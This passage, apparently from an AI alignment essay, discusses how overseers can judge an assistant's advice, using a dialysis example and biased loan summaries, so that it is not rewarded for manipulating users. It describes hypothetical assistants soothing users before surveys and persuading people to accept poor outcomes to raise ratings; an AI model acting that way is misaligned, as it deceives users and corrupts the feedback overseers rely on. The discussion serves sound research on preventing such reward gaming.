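A developer could combine the methods by showing overseers how earlier users fared and then having them judge each new answer without seeing its result. The overseers would learn that people cope well with dialysis, and soothing a particular user before the survey would not directly increase the assistant's reward. The developer should ask the overseers whether the advice will help the person in a way that the person would accept now. If they had to predict late ratings instead, they could approve of manipulation because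 it would raise those ratings. Farquhar and colleagues point out a similar problem with traders in a prediction market, who might approve the biased loan summaries because they could see that these would lead to high rewards.

The records used for training can also reflect the influence of an earlier version of the assistant. If that version talked people into being content with poor results, overseers who trust its users' ratings will approve the same advice again. Reports from people who never used the assistant, like those of the dialysis patients, don't have this problem.
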